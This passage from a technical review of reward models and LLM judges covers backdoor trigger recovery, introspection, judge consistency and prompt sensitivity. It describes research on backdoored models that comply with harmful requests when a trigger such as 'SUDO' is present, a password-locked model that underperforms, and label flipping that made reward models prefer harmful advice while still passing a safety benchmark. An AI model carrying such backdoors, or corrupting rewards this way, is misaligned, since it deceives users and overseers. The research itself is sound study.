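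The team suggests that the smaller models lacked the necessary reasoning ability and that its backdoors were more complex. Some of the failure may also come from a difference between the training and test tasks. In the reversed training, the models received a response and had to produce the whole prompt, but in the test they received a harmful request and had to name the missing trigger.

A model can follow its trigger almost perfectly and still be unable to report it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. It chose correctly in nearly 100% of new cases. But when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than it had before this training, and well below the results Betley's team had obtained. The ability to report a backdoor therefore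 seems to depend on the model or the details of training.

Models can report a behaviour much more easily when it doesn't depend on a condition. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny add-on to one layer of each model. Risk-seeking models then described their behaviour correctly in all of their answers, and models that wrote insecure code did so in 85%. Many of the questions offered only two options, such as "secure or insecure", so answering them is much easier than producing an unknown trigger.

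### Working out an input and remembering one

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) includes an example in which a model inverts a function by writing out its reasoning. The prompt gave Gemini, a Google model, the examples f(24) = 25, f(3) = 4 and f(176) = 177, and Gemini concluded that f adds 1. When the user asked which X would give f(X) = "p", Gemini reasoned that it needed the letter before "p". The paper offers this only as an illustration, because adding 1 is such a common function.

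Anyone who knows that a function subtracts 1 can find the input by adding 1 to the output. Treutlein's models had the information they needed to do this, but they had to answer without writing out any steps, so nobody knows whether they worked it out that way.

Reasoning doesn't help in the same way with a trigger. The rule "comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains SUDO" is short and simple, but the model can't state it without the word that the question asks for. Nothing about a harmful response points to "SUDO" rather than any other word, so the model has to recall an arbitrary association, as it did with the invented film directors. A rule's simplicity therefore matters less than whether the model can work out the missing part from what it already knows.

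Treutlein's arithmetic models and Shen's ordinary backdoored models both learned to predict only the output, yet the arithmetic models could produce inputs and the backdoored models could not produce their triggers. Whether training made the model predict the input therefore does not explain the difference by itself. Betley's results with reversed examples suggest that predicting the input during training matters much more when the answer has to come from memory. The arithmetic models had a further advantage, because the numbers they needed as inputs also appeared as outputs in other examples, whereas the backdoored models had never had to write their triggers.

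Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse may not apply to their functions because the functions are simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new entities, and because the models had already learned how to invert a function during pretraining.

Wang and colleagues' work suggests how fine-tuning could draw on that knowledge. In several tasks, fine-tuning had much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state. For the function task, adding the vector only at the function's made-up name was enough. They propose that the vector steers the model towards a concept it already has. If so, learning what "kwoats" means might resemble learning a new word for an operation the model already knows how to invert. They tested whether models could describe the functions, but not whether they could invert them, so the point about inverses is a guess.

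A reward model could contain both kinds of rule. It might be able to reason backwards from a preference for accurate explanations. If its raters also happened to favour responses with a certain stock phrase, that phrase would act more like a trigger, and the model might reward it consistently without being able to name it.

### Finding a trigger by trial and error

The forward direction can still help a model to find its trigger. After adding reversed examples, Shen and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers attach it to ten prompts and record the share A that produce the bad behaviour. A second score, L, runs from 0 to 1 and favours short triggers. The reward is

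R = (A + A × L) / 2.

This formula does not contain the true trigger. In one run, the proposal "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09, "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string scored 0.83, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.975.

The team tried this on five backdoors. Before this stage, no model scored above 0.008 for naming its trigger, with five guesses per prompt. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. One trigger was the sequence "cf, mn, bb, az", which a model would be very unlikely to guess by chance, so the search probably drew on traces that earlier training had left in the weights. But all five models had also been trained on reversed examples, which may have left those traces, so the results don't show that forward training alone would have been enough.

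The Qwen model also produced phrases that led to insecure code but were not the implanted trigger. These are wrong answers for someone trying to find the backdoor, but similarly unexpected answers could be acceptable to someone who wants any response that would earn a given score.

### Models that report their own preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used rules much closer to those of a reward model. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes. Each attribute i had a random weight w_i between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score,

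score = Σ w_i x_i,

where x_i is the value of the attribute on a common scale. Suppose just two attributes mattered, with a weight of 80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height. On a scale from 0 to 1, a condo with light of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.2 scores 40 − 12 = 28. One with light of 0.7 and a ceiling of 0.9 scores 56 − 54 = 2, so Macbeth takes the first.

The researchers showed the models the choices but never the weights. To find out what the models had learned, they fitted a logistic regression to the models' new choices. A logistic regression on the differences between two options is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the weighted score. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute.

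The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, and for GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.50. Before this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but it means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. All sizes learned to make the right choices, but only the largest showed signs of being able to report the new preferences. In a separate run, that model learned to choose well long before it could report its weights accurately:

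| Model | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the weights behind the choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B, early in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 32B, later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the early stage, Qwen3 chose almost as well as GPT-4o but was much worse at reporting the rule it followed. Accuracy on comparisons, the usual measure of a reward model, is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can state its own rule.

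Atkinson and colleagues think the delay may depend on where the network stores the preferences. When they removed parts of the fine-tuning layer by layer, the later version of the model reacted five or six layers closer to the input than the other, as if the preferences had moved in that direction. Preferences stored there might be available to the parts of the network that put things into words. To test this, the researchers retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its preferences, and its reports became markedly better.

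Training on reports also helps. Plunkett and colleagues showed their models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an add-on module that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses a similar module, and its training set includes models that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. Both modules correct the problem, but they learn from labelled descriptions, so these results don't show that forward training alone can solve it.

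Some reverse questions would be easy to answer if a judge could report its weights. For example, Macbeth's two weights imply that his ideal condo is bright with low ceilings. Plunkett's and Atkinson's teams tested whether models could report the weights, but not whether they could use them to design an option. Scalar reward models can't report their weights because they output only a number.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

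In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of real preferences people or models could state as explicit criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts with real-world judgements, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a joke received. One model predicted these judgements from the texts themselves, and another predicted them using only each text's scores on criteria that a program could check or that a language model could apply from a written description. The gap between their predictions measures what the criteria missed, after allowing for useful criteria that the search had not found.

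By this measure, explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, maths, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several other explanations for the missing part, but they don't claim that it is knowledge nobody could express. A judge of short stories might learn this part from examples and use it in its verdicts. But if it wrote a story by reasoning from its stated criteria, the story could meet them all and still lack something that readers had rewarded.

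## Asking a judge which answer is worse

Judges often fail to say which of two responses is worse, even though both responses are in the prompt and they have nothing to recall. A judge only has to compare the responses, as it does when asked which is better, and name the other one. It doesn't need to put its preferences into words.

### The arithmetic for two responses and for three

With a scalar reward model, asking which of two responses is worse instead of which is better only changes the sign of the reward difference, so the two answers are always consistent. Only a judge can give inconsistent answers, because it has to process the question itself.

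With three or more responses, identifying the best one no longer identifies the worst. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each response a weight w = e^r and builds the ranking from the top. The chance that a response comes first is its weight divided by the total weight. The same rule then picks second place from the remaining responses.

Let responses a, b and c have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Response c comes last in two of the six possible rankings:

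P(a, then b, then c) = 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381

P(b, then a, then c) = 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.229

Response c is therefore last with probability 0.610.

Suppose that raters pick the worst response directly. Changing the sign of a reward turns the weight w into 1/w, so the weights for being worst are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 7/4. Raters pick c as the worst with probability 1 / (7/4), or 0.571.

Both calculations are correct, but they assume that raters choose in different ways. Both give the same probabilities for every pair (c is worse than b with probability 2/3), so no number of pairwise comparisons can show which one describes the raters. Under both, c is the most likely to be worst, but a, the strongest response, comes last 10.5% of the time when raters rank from the top and 14.3% when they pick the worst first. A developer who needs the probability that each response is worst has to ask raters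 for the worst response or assume how they choose.

### Two measures of consistency

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured how often judges contradict themselves about pairs. Let F(x, y) be the response that the judge names as better when x comes first in the prompt, and G(x, y) the one it names as worse. For n responses x₁ to xₙ, the two measures are

order consistency = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} 1[F(x_i, x_j) = F(x_j, x_i)]

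negation invariance = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} 1[G(x_i, x_j) ≠ F(x_i, x_j)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Order consistency, which the paper calls commutativity, is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers the same response after a swap. Negation invariance is the share of questions for which the judge names one response as better and the other as worse. It counts each pair twice, once in each order.

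Neither measure requires the judge to be right, and a judge can do well on one and fail the other completely. Some simple habits would produce these scores:

| Judge's habit | Order consistency | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the responses and reads the question | 100% | 100% |
| Compares the responses but treats "worse" as "better" | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "A" | 0% | 0% |
| Calls the first response better and the second worse | 0% | 100% |
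| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |

### How early judges scored

Liu and colleagues tested ten language models on three kinds of comparison. The first used 100 source texts with 16 summaries each, and the judge had to say which of two summaries was more coherent, or which was less so. The second used 21 questions with 20 web passages each and asked which passage was more or less relevant. The third used short stories and asked whether one event happened later, or earlier, than another. The models date from 2024 or before, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Five of them scored as follows when they answered without written reasoning:

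| Judge | Summaries: order | Summaries: negation | Passages: order | Passages: negation | Events: order | Events: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 59.3% | 84.0% | 62.9% | 76.9% | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 48.9% | 73.3% | 79.1% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 66.9% | 75.1% | 55.5% | 39.4% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 86.5% | 66.9% |
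| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 72.8% | 84.9% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 91.1% |

Llama-3-8B picked the same summary as both better and worse in slightly more than half of cases, compared with 15.1% for Deepseek-chat-v2. Phi-3-mini scored well below chance on passages, so it must often have answered both questions with the same letter.

A model could score high on negation invariance and still judge summaries poorly. Llama-2-13B scored almost the same as Deepseek-chat-v2 on summaries, but it agreed with human raters on only 58.3% of pairs, compared with 72.7% for Deepseek. Its low order consistency suggests that it often chose by position and then switched letters when the question was reversed. Llama-3-8B had lower negation invariance, but it agreed with human raters on 67.8% of pairs and usually kept its preference when the summaries swapped places, so it had more trouble with the word "worse" than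 with judging the summaries.

Some of the contradictions probably come from pairs of nearly equal quality. The judges could not declare a tie, and among 16 summaries of one text, many pairs must be about equally coherent. A judge that answered perfectly on clear pairs and guessed on the closest 40% would score 80% on both measures. But guessing can't explain Llama-3-8B's result on summaries, because the same close pairs appeared in the order test, where the model scored 27 points higher.

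Written reasoning did not reliably help. Across the ten models and three tasks, it raised negation invariance in 14 cases and lowered it in 16. It lowered the score for eight of the ten models on passages but raised it for seven on events. Phi-3-mini's score rose from 39.4% to 80.5% on passages and fell from 75.1% to 43.0% on summaries. Liu and colleagues suspect that a judge may apply a slightly different standard each time it reasons through a comparison.

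### Order effects in newer judges

Swapping the order of the answers still changes the verdicts of more recent models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 44.4%, and Llama-3-8B on 76.2%. Llama-3-8B was far more consistent in Liu's tests. One likely reason is that Feng's judges could declare a tie, so a tie in one order and a winner in the other counted as an inconsistency.

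Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judges in the study, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. In these cases, all the answers came from one model, as they do when a developer uses a judge to pick the best of many samples or to supply rewards in training. Feng and colleagues also tested human evaluators with the same procedure and found that their verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent for about a third of the pairs, so a judge's inconsistency on such pairs doesn't necessarily mean it misunderstood the task. Having the judge write its own criteria before comparing the answers reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

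A user can also ask in both orders and average the probabilities. In a ranking experiment by Liu and colleagues, averaging raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.277 to 0.312 for Mistral-7B, which had an order consistency of 59.9%. Llama-3-8B, which had an order consistency of 76.1%, gained only 0.012.

Order swaps can also help identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimated the risk of trusting a panel of judges on a given item, partly from how much the judges' probabilities shifted after changes such as a swap. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 34.3% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time on the half of the items with the lowest estimated risk.

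### Training with and without the word "worse"

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called REPAIR, which cleans up the training comparisons before a judge learns from them. It first gives each response a score,

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons,

and ranks the responses by that score. It then discards the original comparisons and generates new ones from the ranking, which cannot contradict each other.

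Suppose a rater compares four summaries, P, Q, R and S, and prefers Q to R, R to S, S to Q, and P to both Q and R. The first three preferences form a cycle. The scores are 1 for P, 0 for S and −1/3 each for Q and R, so the new data rank P above the other three and S above Q and R. They leave out the comparison between Q and R, which are tied, add one between P and S that the rater never made, and reverse the rater's preference for R over S. The new data are consistent, but they are not guaranteed to be closer to what the rater thought.

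REPAIR's optional last step adds a second training example for each comparison, in which the question is which response is worse and the answer is reversed.

To test the method, the researchers took 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of the labels to imitate careless rating. REPAIR turned these into 30,900 comparisons, or 61,800 with the reversed questions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each version and tested it on 200 new examples.

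| Training data | Agreement with people | Order consistency | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons, "better" only | 70.3% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR, "better" only | 70.1% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR, "better" and "worse" | 69.7% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

This directly tests whether forward training carries over to the polarity reversal. Learning which summaries people prefer made the judge more accurate and much less sensitive to order, but slightly lowered its negation invariance. Training on examples that used the word "worse" raised negation invariance by 27 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

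The same thing happened when the judge learned to compare search results. Training only on "more relevant" questions raised agreement with the reference labels from 57.2% to about 75%, but negation invariance fell from 64.7% to about 63%. Adding the reversed questions raised negation invariance to 85.5%. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers cut the REPAIR data on summaries to the size of the original set, negation invariance was 61.7% without the reversed questions and 84.5% with them.

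If the judge trained only on "better" had ignored the question, it would have given the same letter both times and scored close to zero on negation invariance, instead of 60.8%. But that score doesn't measure how often it correctly identified the worse summary. If the 70.1% accuracy and the 60.8% negation invariance applied to the same pairs, its accuracy on "worse" could be anywhere between 31% and 91%. Comparing the "worse" answers with the human labels would be enough to measure it directly.

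### When the reversed question works better

If a judge contradicts itself when asked which answer is better and then which is worse, one of its verdicts must be wrong, but it isn't always the one on the reversed question. In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) tested Goal-Reversed Prompting, in which the user asks only for the worse answer and takes the other as the winner. They replaced "better" with "worse" in the instructions, reversed the meaning of the two verdict labels, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

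The test pairs came from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one of the two answers is objectively correct. There were 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. On the GPT-4o pairs, with a detailed prompt that told judges to write their own answer first, the results were:

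| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.71% | 66.23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.14% | 59.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00% | 66.00% |

A perfectly negation-invariant judge would score the same in both columns. Claude gained six points, so its results changed on at least 21 of the 350 pairs. Gemini's gain is only eight pairs, which could be due to chance.

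Song and colleagues offer two explanations but don't claim to have proved either. The first is that a judge can reject an answer after finding one error, but must check the whole answer to endorse it. Claude's large gain in mathematics, from 60.71% to 76.79%, fits this explanation, but GPT-4o gained most on general knowledge and lost slightly in mathematics. The second is that models trained to be agreeable endorse weak answers too readily, and asking for the worse answer counteracts this. But leniency towards both answers doesn't explain why a judge would prefer the wrong one.

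A third possible explanation is that asking for the worse answer makes a judge's verdicts more consistent without making any single verdict more likely to be right. This could raise the score because a pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time in each order. If its errors in the two orders are independent, it is right both times on 64% of the pairs. If it makes its errors on the same pairs in both orders, it is right both times on 80%. Song and colleagues report that inconsistent verdicts seemed to become rarer, but acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from a gain in accuracy.

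They also conclude that weaker judges gain less, because a judge that can't check an answer when asked which is better can't do so when asked which is worse. This is plausible, but they have little evidence for it. They left the three weakest judges out of the reversed test because they had done so badly on the ordinary question. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 16%, below the 25% expected from random guessing under this rule. Of the three judges they did include, Gemini was the weakest on the GPT-4o pairs and gained the least there. But on the pairs written by Claude, Gemini gained 6.00 points, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o and 1.85 for Claude. With a short prompt instead of the detailed one, all three gained between 4 and 5 points.

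### A preference for the word "No"

A judge may also contradict itself because it favours one answer word regardless of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a way to measure this bias. They tested decisions to act, not reward models or judgements of responses, but the method would work equally well for a judge.

Each question described a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was wise. A fixed rule scored each case from −3 to +3 by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation. The researchers then estimated each model's criterion, the score at which it was as likely to endorse using the tool as to reject it. A criterion above zero means the model is too cautious.

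They put the same cases to 16 models in three reversed wordings, including "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means that the person should go ahead. A preference for "No" makes a model look cautious under the original wording and reckless under the reversed ones. With τ for the model's actual threshold and b for its preference for "No",

criterion under the original wording = τ + b

criterion under the reversed wordings = τ − b

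so the average of the two gives τ and half the difference gives b. For GLM-4-32B, the criteria were +2.56 and about −4.28. Its actual threshold was therefore −0.86, fairly close to neutral, and its preference for "No" was 3.42, more than half the length of the evidence scale.

Three Qwen3.5 models behaved like GLM. All four answered "Yes" to 15–20% of the questions asking whether a choice was wise, and in most cases to 9–26% of those asking whether it was unwise or a mistake. Their apparent caution was mostly a tendency to answer "No". The other twelve models remained cautious after the correction. Gemma-2-27B, for example, tended to reject the action however the question was worded.

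A habit like this could have affected Liu's test on story events, which also required "Yes" or "No". A model biased toward "No" will answer "No" both when asked whether the first event came later than the second and when asked whether it came earlier. In the tests with two responses, a bias toward the letter A or B would have the same effect. Dong and colleagues needed several wordings of each question to separate the habit from the judgement, which a single score for negation invariance cannot do.

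### Reversing the labels instead of the question

A scalar reward model can't be instructed to pick the worse response, but a developer can reverse its preferences by swapping the labels in its training data. If the worse response in every pair is labelled as chosen, the Bradley-Terry loss favours a model whose score differences have the opposite sign. Swapping the labels for only one subject would test how reversed labels generalise, not how the model handles a reversed question.

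Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tried this on two strong open reward models from the Skywork family, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. They generated 1,000 prompts asking for medical advice, each with a sound response and a plausible but harmful one, and labelled the harmful response as better. They did the same with 1,000 prompts asking for financial advice. For a control set, they used only sound medical advice and labelled the more polite response as better.

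They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects, written by a different language model so that a familiar writing style could not give the answer away. For the Llama-based model, these are the shares of pairs in which the harmful advice scored higher:

| Subject of the test | Before | After politeness training | After medical training | After financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
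| Medicine | 0% | 22.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Finance | 0% | 3.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 0% | 13.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| All eight subjects | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

Across the seven subjects absent from training, the model preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. A thousand examples undid a preference the model had learned from about 26 million pairs. The politeness control shows that further training on a narrow subject does some damage by itself, but far less.

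The models had not reversed all their preferences. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial training and to 78.5% after the medical training. If the sign of every reward had changed, the model would have chosen a wrong answer almost every time. The scores on the benchmark's safety questions were still 89.8% and 85.3%, so someone who checked a downloaded reward model only on this benchmark could easily miss the problem.

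Measurements inside the model are also evidence against a simple change of sign. A scalar reward model computes its reward by comparing an internal vector for the response with a single direction. That direction barely moved during the training. The angle between the vectors for sound and harmful advice fell from 27.6° to about 3.5°, and the harmful ones ended up better aligned with the reward direction. The politeness training also brought the vectors closer together, but the sound advice remained better aligned in most cases.

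The reversal spread much less to open-ended questions that did not ask for advice of the kind used in training. Across eight such questions, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful response in 16.9% of pairs after the medical training and 36.9% after the financial training, compared with 0.5% before either. These shares varied widely by question, and were 69% and 90% on one about a husband but 0% and 3% on one about historical figures.

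Puri and Prakash also used the same pairs to train the ordinary Llama model underlying the reward model. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. They counted a harmful response as preferred if the model gave it a higher average probability per token. The model preferred the harmful response 24.8% of the time before training, 66.8% after the medical training and 71.2% after the financial training, a smaller shift than in the reward model. Models trained this way also wrote 800 answers of their own to the open-ended questions, and an automated grader classed none as harmful.

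## Changing the prompt while the responses stay the same

Swapping the labels in preference data changes which response a reward model prefers, but both responses in each pair still answer the same prompt. When a rater picks the better explanation of why the sky is blue, the choice doesn't show whether that explanation would also suit a question about sunsets. A reward model can therefore fit every comparison without learning which prompt a response suits.

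### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the two explanations of the blue sky, a (scattering) and b (reflection from the sea).

| Response | "Why is the sky blue?" | "Why are sunsets red?" | Sunset prompt after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Response a originally scores 3 under the sky prompt and 2 under the sunset prompt. If we add 5 to every reward under the sunset prompt, a scores 7 there, more than its 3 under the sky prompt. The fit to the training data doesn't change, because a still scores three points more than b under the sunset prompt.

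Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove this for any shift c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

r′(x₁, a) − r′(x₁, b) = r(x₁, a) − r(x₁, b)

r′(x₁, a) − r′(x₂, a) = r(x₁, a) − r(x₂, a) + c(x₁) − c(x₂).

The shift c(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, but the difference in reward for one response under two prompts still includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), which the training data do not determine.

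Some questions about prompts avoid this problem. One is whether the preference between a and b reverses when the prompt changes, which depends only on comparisons within each prompt. Another is how to match two responses to two prompts. The two possible matchings have total scores r(x₁, a) + r(x₂, b) and r(x₁, b) + r(x₂, a), and a shift adds c(x₁) + c(x₂) to both, so it doesn't change which is higher.

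The shift makes no difference when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, or trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It matters when a developer keeps the top 30% of a dataset with many prompts, or accepts every response above a fixed score.

In practice, c(x) can't vary freely from prompt to prompt. A reward model computes every score with the same weights, so raising the scores under one prompt will usually change the scores under similar prompts too. Only experiments can show how comparable this makes scores across prompts.

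### Preferences that reverse with the prompt

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which the better response always depends on an added criterion. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two responses to each prompt and two criteria that favour different responses. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if the criterion is the economic impact on the food industry.

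Another version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a pupil writing the essay for a nutrition class, so the model has to infer what the pupil needs. The researchers call the added text "context", but for a reward model it is part of the prompt. They used 10,167 paired examples for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

| Model | Original prompt only | With the criterion | With the scenario |
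|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B (scalar) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM 7B (scalar) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B (judge) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The accuracies in the first column are close to 50% by design, because each response is right for one of the two criteria. UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary scalar reward models, but both chose correctly about 87% of the time when the prompt included the criterion. Mistral RM got 86.7% of single comparisons right, so it must have been right under both criteria for at least 73% of the response pairs. For those pairs, its scores also match each response to the correct criterion, even if a prompt raises or lowers both responses' scores by the same amount.

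Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the test is fairly easy, because they aimed for clear cases on which people would agree. In the pizza example, the criterion and the response it favours share the word "nutritional". Both scalar models did 10 to 12 points worse with scenarios.

To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 comparisons from the two versions of the dataset and a general preference dataset. The resulting context-aware reward model did about as well as people on new prompts of the same kind. The extra training also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a separate benchmark that states preferences in system prompts, which are standing instructions to a chatbot. Llama 3 Instruct 70B scored 68.7% on that benchmark.

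Reward models respond much less to instructions that conflict with general quality. The team told the models to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. On 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, UltraRM agreed with the human choice 77.1% of the time without this instruction and 71.9% with it. Fully reversed verdicts would have given 22.9%. The context-aware model's agreement fell further, from 77.2% to 51.8%, but its preference still didn't reverse, so training on pairs of acceptable responses did not make it prefer bad ones.

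Users often leave their criterion unstated, and the model then has to guess it. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two responses under the right criterion c, Δ̂_c the model's estimate of it, and ĉ the criterion that the model guesses. Pitis and colleagues show that

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

Suppose the true difference is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 under the right criterion but −1 under the criterion it infers. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the responses and 2.5 from inferring the wrong criterion.

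Guessing the criterion for each comparison was a serious obstacle on Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 supplied a likely criterion, the context-aware model's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response people chose, but a criterion written with that knowledge may reveal the preferred response.

A rater's past choices are a fairer source of information. The team invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile of each user from 32 of their choices. With this profile in the prompt, the context-aware model predicted the user's other choices with 76.2% accuracy, compared with 52.8% without a profile and 80.3% with the true profile. Inferring a rater's criteria from their choices is a kind of reversed question, but GPT-4 Turbo made the inference here, not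 the reward model.

### A prompt for each of four responses

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) made a harder test in which the responses differ mainly in style. Seven language models supplied the responses, four for each original prompt, in styles that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, it matched a terse, highly formal response with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

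The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses. Each of the new prompts also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per set. A model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order. It would be right in exactly half of the pairwise comparisons and would pick the right response from all four exactly a quarter of the time. The best of the 24 reward models and judges did better than that, but not by a wide margin:

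| Model | Pairs correct | Right choice from four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once (judge) | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once (judge) | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The Qwen3 judge is about 30 times the size of the Skywork model but was no more accurate, and its rankings usually changed when the same request was reworded. The last column is a strict measure, since the whole order has to stay the same, even among responses that don't suit the prompt.

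Scores are much lower on this benchmark than on the criteria of Pitis and colleagues, though the two teams tested different models. A stated criterion specifies what the model should look for, whereas a request for a workshop explanation only implies a style. A reward model may also have a general preference, perhaps for detailed answers, that outweighs such hints. Because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, some prompts may not favour the intended response clearly enough.

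Zhou and Li always compare responses under the same prompt. Their scores could also show which of the four prompts each response suits best, but the undetermined shifts would affect that comparison. Matching all four responses to the four prompts at once would avoid this problem.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

Reward models may do poorly on such tests because they rely too heavily on the response. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons of chatbot responses. They then deleted more and more of the conversation before the response, starting at the beginning. The model chose the better response 72.0% of the time with the whole conversation, 68.5% without the first 90%, and 61.8% without the first 97%.

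The researchers conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and mostly judged the response alone. But they also found that the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of the conversation, so the last 10% may often contain the question being answered. The result with only 3% left is stronger evidence of a shortcut, although some responses are bad whatever the question was.

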